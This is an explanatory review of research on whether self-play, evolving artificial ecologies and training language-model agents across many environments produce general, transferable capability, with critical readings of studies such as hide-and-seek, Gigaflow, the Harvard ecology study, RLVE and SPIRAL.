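The shelter construction result is the strongest evidence against the idea that the agents had acquired general capability. Hiders had built shelters in millions of games, yet this experience slowed them down when they had to build one around a cylinder.

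Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt. They suggest that the three better results came from reusing what the network had learned about representing objects and positions, while improving on the other two would have required reusing whole skills. If they are right, the agents might have had useful abilities that this retraining method couldn't bring out, though the transfer would still count as weak.

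The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. In lock and return, performance improved at every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. This suggests that the autocurriculum improved their memory or navigation. In object counting, agents from the first stage did far better than all the comparisons, but later agents lost this ability. In the two construction tests, performance had little to do with the stage. Agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as agents that had learned to build, use ramps and defend against ramps.

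Without further training, the agents also coped with somewhat more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met before. For example, the hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six of them instead of at most three. These games are similar to the original, so a narrow skill could be enough to handle them.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hide-and-seek has an inherently bounded set of strategies and that agents would probably not progress beyond the six stages without changes to the game. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) makes the general point that, in theory, an autocurriculum is limited only by the strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. In hide-and-seek, the agents seem to have reached the environment's limit while still far from anything like general intelligence.

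### Hiding objects and driving cars

*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which one agent hid an object in a realistic simulated room and another searched for it. The researchers then froze the part of the hider or seeker that processed what it saw and tested what information it contained. A simple classifier could tell whether an object was inside a container or behind it 71.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative. For tracking an object that had gone out of sight, the figures were 64% and 59.6%.

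Some of this learning carried over to photographs. In recognising types of scene, networks trained on the hiding game scored 19.6, compared with 6.3 for networks trained on navigation and 41.1 for networks trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. This transfer is broader than in Baker and colleagues' tests, but it concerns perception, and competition was only part of the training. Weihs and colleagues could not get good image processing from existing reinforcement learning methods alone, so they added tasks such as predicting how an action would change the view. These tasks may account for much of the improvement.

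The strongest evidence of transfer since then comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network in Gigaflow, a simulator with up to 150 road users at a time. Copies of the network controlled every road user, from lorries to pedestrians. Each copy had its own destination and mixture of rewards, such as for avoiding collisions, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Some therefore drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No copy could see the others' goals or reward settings, so each had to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

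After 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the network beat specialist systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It had learned on eight artificial maps, but it could also drive on maps of real cities and among other kinds of simulated drivers. In 44,097 scenarios based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

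This is much stronger transfer than the hide-and-seek agents showed, but every test involved driving, and the reward already specified much of what counts as good driving. The researchers also supplied the variety in maps, vehicles and driving styles. The result shows that self-play can produce a robust skill across one broad domain, but not how much of that skill came from the agents' effects on one another.

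Later studies of self-play driving have been less encouraging. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that policies trained purely by self-play with standard rewards had adapted too closely to their training opponents and failed to cope when tested among simulated drivers with varied behaviour. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas using only a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies got through intersections without collisions in the researchers' own scenarios but fell short of Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. If all the drivers in training are copies of one network, an agent can learn to expect others to behave as it does.

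### Letting a rival or a language model choose the tasks

Some researchers have tried to make the environment adapt along with the agents. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes an attacker that learns to generate challenges for a team of defenders. The defenders' survival time rose over training but fluctuated, which the paper attributes to the attacker finding new strategies. But trained attackers used the same tactic in 98.2% of episodes, which casts some doubt on the paper's claim that the method produces an endless stream of new worlds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) covers MAESTRO, a method that chooses both the environment and the opponent, since a layout that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another.

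Language models can now do part of this work. STAR-MARL (2026) uses one to break a known final task for several agents into smaller tasks. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026), a model that can interpret video recommended training tasks for teams of agents fighting small battles in the game StarCraft. After each task, the model received a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommended what to practise next. In one case, a team had a 0% win rate but had come close to winning. The model recommended continuing with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

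After 16 tasks, the teams trained further on each of three unfamiliar maps. The table shows the share of battles they then won, averaged over five runs.

| Earlier training | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Tasks chosen without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
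| Tasks chosen with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

The video made a large difference on the second map and probably helped on the third. On the first map, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Part of the advantage may come from the poor training settings that all these teams shared. When Pantè and colleagues trained teams from scratch with the best known settings for each map, those teams did better than the video-guided ones on two maps and about as well on the other. Finding those settings had taken about 17 billion steps per map, roughly 100 times as many as the whole video-guided curriculum.

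The opponents in these battles were the game's built-in programs, which don't learn. The language model set new challenges by choosing among existing maps and difficulty levels, so the experiment doesn't test whether competing agents can create challenges for one another. The model's choices also rely on its training on human data, whereas Leibo and colleagues hoped that interaction between agents would make such guidance unnecessary.

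## Simulated populations that evolve without a reward

The hide-and-seek agents had rivals, but they still learned from a score researchers chose. In an *artificial ecology*, agents evolve without such a score. They live in a simulated world with limited resources, die if they run out, and reproduce if they gather enough. This is closer to how human intelligence evolved. The agents also change the world their descendants inherit.

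### Survival in place of reward

Each agent in a typical artificial ecology carries a store of energy. Every action uses some of it, and eating replenishes it. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which gets a copy of the parent's neural network with small random changes to the weights. A change spreads only if the agents that carry it leave more descendants. If two lineages start with equal numbers and one leaves 2% more surviving offspring per generation, it outnumbers the other by about 20,000 to 1 after 500 generations.

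Researchers still influence what evolves, because they decide how much agents gain from food and lose with each action. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), agents evolved without a reward, but a separate search had chosen the settings of their world. The search scored settings by the sum of the cubes of the agents' lifetimes, which favoured settings that produced many long-lived agents.

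Tierra, a precursor to Avida, was an artificial ecology of self-copying programs. Some evolved into parasites that used other programs' processor time to reproduce. Both systems produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new kinds gradually stopped appearing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs by estimating how many of their instructions affected their behaviour towards one another. Over a run of six billion instructions, the programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity didn't increase. One 80-instruction program from the start of the run had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program from much later had a complexity of only 34. In Avida, complexity did increase when researchers gave programs extra processor time for solving arithmetical problems, which amounts to a reward.

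### The Harvard ecology study

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) tested whether much larger populations would evolve more complex behaviour. The worlds were square grids, 64 to 1,024 cells on a side, and the largest held over 60,000 agents at once. Most runs lasted two million steps unless the population died out first.

Agents needed water, energy and biomass. They used energy and water whenever they acted, and had to collect extra biomass to reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changed, because agents left whatever they were carrying where they died. Energy grew back slowly on uneaten biomass. Agents also aged, and in some experiments they could attack, killing every agent in a three-by-three square in front of them.

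Each agent had a network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. All agents could sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. Some also had a compass, and some could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells around them.

### Long trips for food

The first experiment simulated a beach, with water on one side and land on the other. In one run on a 256-by-256 grid, agents without a compass wandered onto land, failed to find their way back and died there. Their bodies moved biomass out of the water, where the survivors needed it, and this eventually destroyed the population. After 125,000 steps almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

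In a similar run with a compass, the population also shrank at first. Around step 150,000, some agents began walking inland to eat the biomass and returning to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour *mining* and counted it as present when the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. The table shows how many of four runs at each size developed mining and how many died out.

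| Cells per side | Starting population | Compass: mined | Compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four runs per condition is very few, so Bejjani and colleagues ran 192 more on the grids with 128 and 512 cells per side. At any given time, populations on the larger grid were about six times as likely to discover mining as those on the smaller one, and about one twenty-fifth as likely to die out. This result contradicts the researchers' statement at one point that mining came sooner in smaller worlds. A compass made the discovery of mining about 35 times as likely.

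Mining also depended on the shape of the land. When agents had a compass and the world was 512 cells per side, all four populations mined on an island and on an isthmus, but only three of four did around a channel and two of four around a lake. The other populations died out. The researchers suggest that agents on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no rule that simple works around a lake or channel. This makes mining look more like a narrow skill than a general ability to navigate.

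### Why size helped

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side. They compared four large worlds with 16 medium ones and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and starting population the same. Mining appeared in all four large worlds and 15 of the medium ones but did not appear reliably in the small ones. They conclude that size changes the ecology itself.

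This comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that large worlds do better per run because they contain more patches of land, even if each patch works exactly like a small world. Suppose, for illustration, that each patch has a 30% chance of producing miners. A world of 16 such patches would have a 99.7% chance of producing them somewhere, and their descendants could then spread to the rest. Likewise, a population dies out only if it fails in every patch.

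Under either explanation, size improves reachability because a larger population tries more mutations and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. The effect depended on how many agents the world could support. On the 256-by-256 grid, populations that started with 128 agents developed mining as often as those that started with 8,192, because the available resources soon brought all the populations to a similar size.

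Grid size also affected which networks worked. On the same grid, all the populations with the smallest networks (about 8,000 weights) died out, as did half of those with the largest (about 78,000). On a grid with 512 cells per side, populations with either network size mined consistently. The researchers suggest that small networks have fewer good solutions to find and large ones have more possibilities to search through, so both benefit from a larger population.

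### Sight and attacks

In the second experiment, agents lived in an open ocean and could attack one another. All had a compass, but only some could see. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Cells per side | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
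| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents became better at finding food. On a grid with 512 cells per side, they spent about 53% of their time eating and 26% moving, while blind agents spent 40% eating and 42% moving. Sighted populations were also larger and more stable.

The evidence for skilled predation is weaker. In the two largest worlds, sighted agents attacked less often than blind ones and killed more per attack. In smaller worlds, blind agents had similar numbers of kills per attack. Bejjani and colleagues found that some of these high rates occurred when blind agents crowded together and even a badly aimed attack could hit several, so kills per attack depend on crowding as well as skill.

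### What foragers without memory can show

An agent without memory can still make a round trip, because it can sense how much water it is carrying. A rule such as "go inland with plenty of water and return when it runs low" might be enough. But the agent can't remember where it last found food. Its weights also don't change during its life, so only later generations can improve on its behaviour.

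The study shows that useful behaviour can evolve without a reward and that sensors and population size affect how reliably it does. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour only in the worlds where they evolved and didn't test them on unfamiliar tasks, so the study doesn't show that the agents acquired general capability. John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that Aaron Walsman, who led the study, doesn't intend it as a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term. Walsman wants to know what it would take to evolve a virtual octopus or bird, and says nobody knows yet whether that requires a huge world or just a well-designed one.

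In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) gave thousands of agents recurrent networks, which provide memory, and let them evolve in a world where food grew back fastest near other food. In three of five runs, the population and its food supply eventually collapsed. The researchers tested 50 agents from one surviving population alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine were less greedy when food was plentiful, and stayed near it instead of eating it all. This behavior had helped in their original world, where uneaten food spread.

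These nine agents adapted their behaviour to conditions they met during their lives, which the other 41 did not clearly do. But an agent that can see how much food is nearby may not need memory to respond to it, and Hamon and colleagues left the role of memory for future work.

### When populations change their own niches

*Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) lets the tendency to change the environment evolve, whereas the beach agents changed theirs by accident. Each simulated organism has no neural network or senses and consists of four numbers: the conditions it prefers, how wide a range it tolerates, how fast it mutates and how much it alters the niche where it reproduces. The model calculates each organism's fitness from how well it suits its niches, so this experiment isn't strictly free of reward.

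A niche's condition is a single number, and a higher number means room for more organisms. The part that organisms have added or removed, b, changes from one generation to the next by

b(new) = 0.5 × b(old) + the sum of this generation's alterations

If organisms add 0.1 in every generation, b rises from 0.1 to 0.15, then to 0.175, and approaches 0.2. The increase makes room for more organisms but may also move the niche outside the range they tolerate.

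With one niche, the population died out in all ten runs. Half of these extinctions came from raising the niche's condition and half from lowering it. The population evolved wider tolerance and kept a high mutation rate, but conditions still changed too much for it to cope. With 20 niches, four of ten populations died out, and with 100, only two did. A population with many niches could leave a damaged one until the changes faded.

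In nine of ten runs with 100 niches, organisms that competed across the whole world went through a kind of arms race. They altered their niche in one direction, evolved to prefer the new conditions, moved into the next niche and repeated the process until they reached the edge of the world. In another run, organisms made their niches uninhabitable, moved to neighboring ones and came back once the original niches had recovered, but the population eventually died out.

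Niche construction selected for adaptability, but the form of adaptability depended on how organisms competed. When they competed across the whole simulated world, individuals evolved to tolerate a wider range of conditions. When they competed within each niche, they evolved faster mutation, which helps a lineage change but makes no individual more capable. In the model, an organism can widen its tolerance by changing one number, whereas a neural network would have to learn the abilities that tolerance requires.

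### Programmable robots

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gave agents much more to build with. These agents have memory, can send messages and can make land more fertile or easier to cross, though it slowly returns to its natural state unless they maintain it. They share the world with robots that don't evolve but that they can reprogram by sending messages.

Lu and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely large world, these robots could carry out any computation. They also programmed some by hand to patrol, carry agents or fertilise large areas, but the robots that agents programmed during evolution did much simpler things. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, agents created diagonal strips of productive land and travelled along them. Robots moved along the same strips and helped produce food. Energy use rose sharply, but the strips later collapsed and energy use fell again.

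Over time, the agents' actions also depended more on messages, although with 256 agents this dependence stayed near zero. The researchers warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions. JaxLife shows that evolved agents can make lasting, useful changes with tools. But the tools' theoretical power is weak evidence of what agents will learn to do with them, because an agent gains nothing from a capable machine until it happens to send messages that make the machine useful.

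### A test with disabled signals

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of an altered environment from everything else that altering it involves. Sharma (2026) tried to do this in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* with a *sham control*, similar to a placebo in a drug trial. In the simulation, 512 agents lived on a grid where two chemicals reacted and spread. At each step, an agent could move, secrete another chemical or do nothing.

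In an earlier version of the simulation, evolution continued after Sharma removed the fitness score, but the agents' behaviour stopped becoming more complex. Sharma predicted that complexity would increase further if agents could secrete a chemical. In the real condition, agents spent 0.05 units of energy to secrete, and the chemical appeared around them. In the sham condition, they used the same amount of energy, but the program didn't release the chemical. Any difference between the two conditions would therefore come from the chemical itself and not from the energy spent.

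Sharma ran each condition ten times for 50,000 generations. The average chemical level was 0.48 in the real condition and zero in the sham, so secretion did change the environment. But complexity, which she estimated from how much a record of the agents' behaviour could be compressed, did not grow in either condition. A second measure, the complexity of the agents' sequences of actions, was 0.068 in both.

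One likely reason is the genome, the sequence of instructions from a fixed alphabet that determined each agent's behaviour. If that alphabet can express only simple behaviour, changing the environment won't produce anything more complex. The result is therefore evidence that changing the environment isn't enough when the genome limits behaviour, but it doesn't show what would happen with a more flexible genome.

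The test may also be flawed. Sharma lists the two original chemicals and the agents' own energy as what agents could sense, but doesn't say whether they could detect the chemical they secreted. If they couldn't, and it had no effect on anything they could detect, agents had no way to tell the two conditions apart and the null result was inevitable. The paper is also short, has a single author and gives only averages for this experiment. It deserves attention mainly for its method, which other researchers could apply to richer simulations.

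Sharma then replaced the fixed alphabet with a small network that generates the agent's policy and can grow through mutation. In four runs of 5,000 generations, the complexity of genomes began to differ between the real and sham conditions, a result she calls preliminary. In a later version, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467, and behaviour stopped becoming more varied when she prevented the networks from growing. But those tests all started from one random seed, and agents performed as well after losing 80% of their connections, so much of the added structure may have been redundant.

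### Why artificial ecologies level off

According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Standish says the usual view of Tierra and Avida is that organisms exhaust a simple environment, but he adds that his own run may have been too short for complexity to build up.

A related explanation is that the system allows only a limited number of forms. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews models that remove this limit by letting organisms combine into larger ones. With 1,000 kinds of cell, there are a million possible rows of two cells and a billion rows of three. A fixed mathematical function gives every structure an arbitrary score, and the structure with the higher score copies itself over its rival. There may therefore always be a larger structure that beats the current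 best.

Some of these models keep producing larger structures without levelling off. But the scores are arbitrary, so a structure doesn't need to do anything new to win. In very large spaces, size can also increase independently of the scores, because the model picks competitors by selecting cells at random, which gives structures with more cells more chances to copy themselves.

Evolution may also stall because one type takes over. Horiguchi and Sayama found more variety when a structure's score sometimes depended on its opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of different structures was highest when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all of them did, no type dominated, but structures stayed small and simple. Improvements can build up only if success depends partly on lasting advantages.

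### Measuring open-endedness

Researchers call evolution *open-ended* if it keeps producing new adaptations or greater complexity without levelling off, though they haven't agreed on a precise definition. One well-known test, *evolutionary activity statistics*, tracks how long components such as genes persist in a population, because useful ones should last longer than they would by chance. Lu and colleagues mention Geb, a 2006 simulation, as the first that researchers said had passed this test, but describe it as relatively simple. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, although an open-ended system may produce novelty they didn't anticipate.

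Another approach is to look for behaviour that doesn't repeat. *PEPA* (2026) describes a test by Adams and colleagues, which an organism passes if its states or the rules governing them take longer to repeat than they could in an equivalent isolated system. For example, an isolated system with 1,024 states and fixed rules must repeat itself within 1,024 steps. An organism that just copied random noise from its surroundings might also pass, even though it had learned nothing.

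Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that producing novel behaviour doesn't show that an agent is getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward ρ:

B(ρ) = min I(θ ; A)

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I is the mutual information between those facts and the agent's action A. The minimum is over all ways of choosing A that earn an average reward of at least ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that B grows in proportion to time. With eight possible actions, B cannot exceed 3 bits, because 3 bits are enough to specify the best one.

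Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment works like an endless row of switches. Each switch changes the reward by its own unknown amount, and about 16% of them increase it. The agent chooses which switches to turn on and observes only a noisy total. They prove that a suitable algorithm can keep finding helpful switches forever. An agent could therefore meet their definition by using one fixed testing procedure to build an ever longer list of good switches, and the list would be useless for any other task.

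## Language-model agents trained in many interactive environments

The agents in artificial ecologies started with random weights, so anything useful they could do had to evolve. A language model has already learned to predict a huge amount of human text before it enters an interactive environment. This stage, called *pretraining*, gives it some ability at almost any task that people write about. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this head start in a model with 7 billion parameters. Before training in any of their five environments, the model scored 67% in BabyAI, a grid world, and between 27% and 34% in the other four.

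Language-model agents begin interactive training with abilities they learned from text. This changes the argument from limited capacity, because it makes broad ability easier to reach. In the invented example, a general procedure took 50 units of capacity to build and brought no reward until it was finished. If pretraining has already built most of that procedure, training in an environment only has to make the model use it more often, and each small step in that direction can raise the reward.

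### More attempts, more tasks or more environments

Suppose an agent is learning to shop on a simulated website. Its developers can collect more *trajectories* (records of complete attempts) for the same purchases. They can add new tasks on the same site, such as finding a kettle for under £30. Or they can add environments with different rules, such as a site with a different kind of search, or a laboratory.

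In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define an environment by its rules, which determine what actions the agent can take, what those actions do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task only sets a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success. Two environments with different code count as the same if the agent couldn't tell them apart however it acted. They argue that only new environments prepare an agent for new rules, but they largely accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules. The paper is a position paper and has no experiments.

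Xi and colleagues found that skill can carry over well between tasks in the same environment. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

### Four hundred kinds of problem

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 training environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind for the model and checks its answers. The tasks include sorting a list of numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles, and finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once.

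Each program adjusts the difficulty of its problems to the model, adding harder ones once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right. This keeps a supply of problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, which are the only ones it can learn from. When the researchers fixed the difficulty at an easy level, learning eventually stopped. When they fixed a range that extended to very hard problems, the model wasted most of its attempts.

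To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments and trained versions of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set included the smaller ones. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from the 50 environments set aside. All four models did better after training on more environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so having more data can't explain the improvement.

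Less practice in each environment could also explain the result, and this is harder to exclude. The total amount of training was the same, so a model trained in 256 environments had far less practice in each. In the small networks described earlier, reducing the data per task was enough to shift them away from stored solutions. The experiment shows that spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments helps, but it doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the effect of less practice at each problem type.

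Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the training improved performance on established benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU-hours in all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Training it instead for 3,600 more GPU-hours on the original 136,000 problems raised the average by 0.49 points.

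Some of that difference may come from the problems being new, since the model had already learned what it could from the old ones. In a second comparison, where both sets of problems were new to the model, training in the 400 environments gave a score about 2 points higher than training on 103,000 mathematics problems. However, two of the six benchmarks tested programming and logic, which the mathematics problems didn't cover.

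RLVE's 400 environments are arguably closer to 400 families of tasks by Zhang and colleagues' definition. In each, the model reads a problem and writes an answer, and nothing it does changes what it sees next. RLVE is good evidence that practising many kinds of problem improves reasoning about new kinds, but it provides less evidence about agents that have to act over many steps in a world with unfamiliar rules.

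### Moving to an unfamiliar environment

Xi and colleagues studied such agents by training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and testing them in all five. The environments were WebShop, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions using a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and AlfWorld (doing household tasks). The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

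| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, average of other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, average of other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the smaller model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in unfamiliar ones. The larger model gained 41 and 3.4, so less than a tenth of the improvement carried over for either model. Across the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar environment tested, the score rose in 28 and fell in 12.

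The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment was on WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.6% to 47.1% after training on SearchQA. The training helped because both environments require searching. Before it, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box. Afterward, it searched for the important details and was better at finding what it needed in the results.

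The largest loss is more puzzling. Training in BabyAI reduced the 7B model's score on WebShop from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's score on WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%.

Training in several environments one after another worked well. A 7B model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, compared with 80.9% for a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed. Models trained in all five environments in sequence did about as well as those trained on a mixture. This shows that one model can hold five sets of skills without much forgetting, but it may have learned them separately rather than finding anything they have in common, since a network with billions of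 parameters may have ample room for all five.

### Rich observations and long plans

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments, and its scores in the other three mostly fell. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck). The table shows results for a version of the model that had first been trained on example episodes from every environment except Sokoban.

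| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt | Change in same environment | Average change in other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that an environment preserves abilities better when its observations contain more information and its tasks require longer plans. Realism seemed to matter less. Training on an abstract puzzle about boxes damaged abilities less than training on a simulation of household chores.

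The measure of planning is questionable. The researchers used the average number of steps per attempt and counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so the measure largely reflects how often the model failed. Ranking the four environments by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by the model's initial failure rate. The environments described as requiring long plans could therefore just be the ones that were difficult for this model.

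The environments that did the least damage also produced some of the smaller gains. To check whether the smaller gains explained the lesser damage, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the model on Sokoban for twice as long, until its gain there reached 68 points. It still ranked above the models trained on WebShop and ALFWorld in unfamiliar environments, though by a smaller margin. This makes the size of the gain a less likely explanation, but four environments are too few to identify the cause. The researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

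They then changed one of the two properties directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the tasks. Training on WebShop without these details had lowered the model's average success rate in other environments from 18.0% to 13.3%. With the details, the rate was 17.7%. The improvement was much smaller for models trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban. Presumably the models learned to pick out what mattered, but none of the three did better in other environments, on average, than before training.

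The two studies found opposite effects even for the same pair of environments. Training on AlfWorld raised the WebShop scores of both of Xi and colleagues' models, but lowered the score of Liu, Guan and colleagues' Llama model from 38.3% to 30.5%. The studies used different models and scored WebShop differently. The Llama model had also just been trained on WebShop, so it had more WebShop skill to lose. Whether training in one environment helps or harms performance in another may depend as much on the model's earlier training as on the environments.

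### Learning mathematics from games

The environments so far had fixed rules and no opponents. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play, so the challenge grew as the model improved. The model played noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Its reward depended only on whether it won, lost or drew. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

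| Model | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

The first three are *base models*, which have not yet had the usual training to follow instructions or solve problems. The last two have had this training, and they gained far less.

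Training on a variety of games added little. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone, so this three-card game was enough for about nine-tenths of the improvement. The choice of opponent mattered more. A model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5% of them, but its benchmark progress levelled off. In self-play, the model kept winning only about half its games.

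Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for reasoning patterns that the games might have taught. They used another language model to classify 290 records of play and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often each pattern appeared late in training.

| Pattern | In games | In mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |
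| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |

The researchers interpret these figures as rates of transfer, with case analysis transferring almost completely and expected value much less. But case analysis is common in mathematics, and the model's pretraining data included solutions that use it. A pattern could therefore be equally common in the games and in mathematics without having transferred between them. A better measure would be how much each pattern increased in mathematics during training, preferably compared with a model that wasn't trained on the games.

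### What a win rewards

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *STRATAGEM* that winning doesn't separate transferable reasoning from tricks that work in only one game. One poker player might fold because it has the lowest card and a bet usually means strength. Another might list the possible outcomes and calculate expected values. If both fold, they get the same reward, but only the second method would help with a mathematics problem.

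In SPIRAL, rewarding wins was not enough by itself to keep the model reasoning. Self-play became unstable when the researchers removed a correction for the advantage that one player may have, such as moving first. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on the benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%.

Stratagem adds two grades for the reasoning to the reward for winning. It replaces A, the amount by which a result exceeds the usual result for that player, with

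A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops from turn to turn. Suppose a win gives A = 0.8. If the model won with a rule of thumb (φ = 0.1, ψ = −0.5), the result is −0.02, so training slightly discourages what it did. If it won with careful general reasoning (φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.5), the result is 0.82. The multiplier has a less helpful effect on losses, because a loss after abstract reasoning counts for more than a loss after a rule of thumb. The method therefore relies on abstract reasoning winning fairly often, or on the second grade making up the difference.

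Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games with SPIRAL and with Stratagem. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the base model solved 20 (50%), the SPIRAL model 18 (45%) and the Stratagem model 24 (60%), so the scores differ by at most six problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues had reported 61.6% for SPIRAL with the same model and benchmark. This gap of nearly 17 points suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of training and testing. SPIRAL did help on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, where Feng and colleagues found that it raised the score from 24.3% to 42.3%, slightly above Stratagem's 41.5%.

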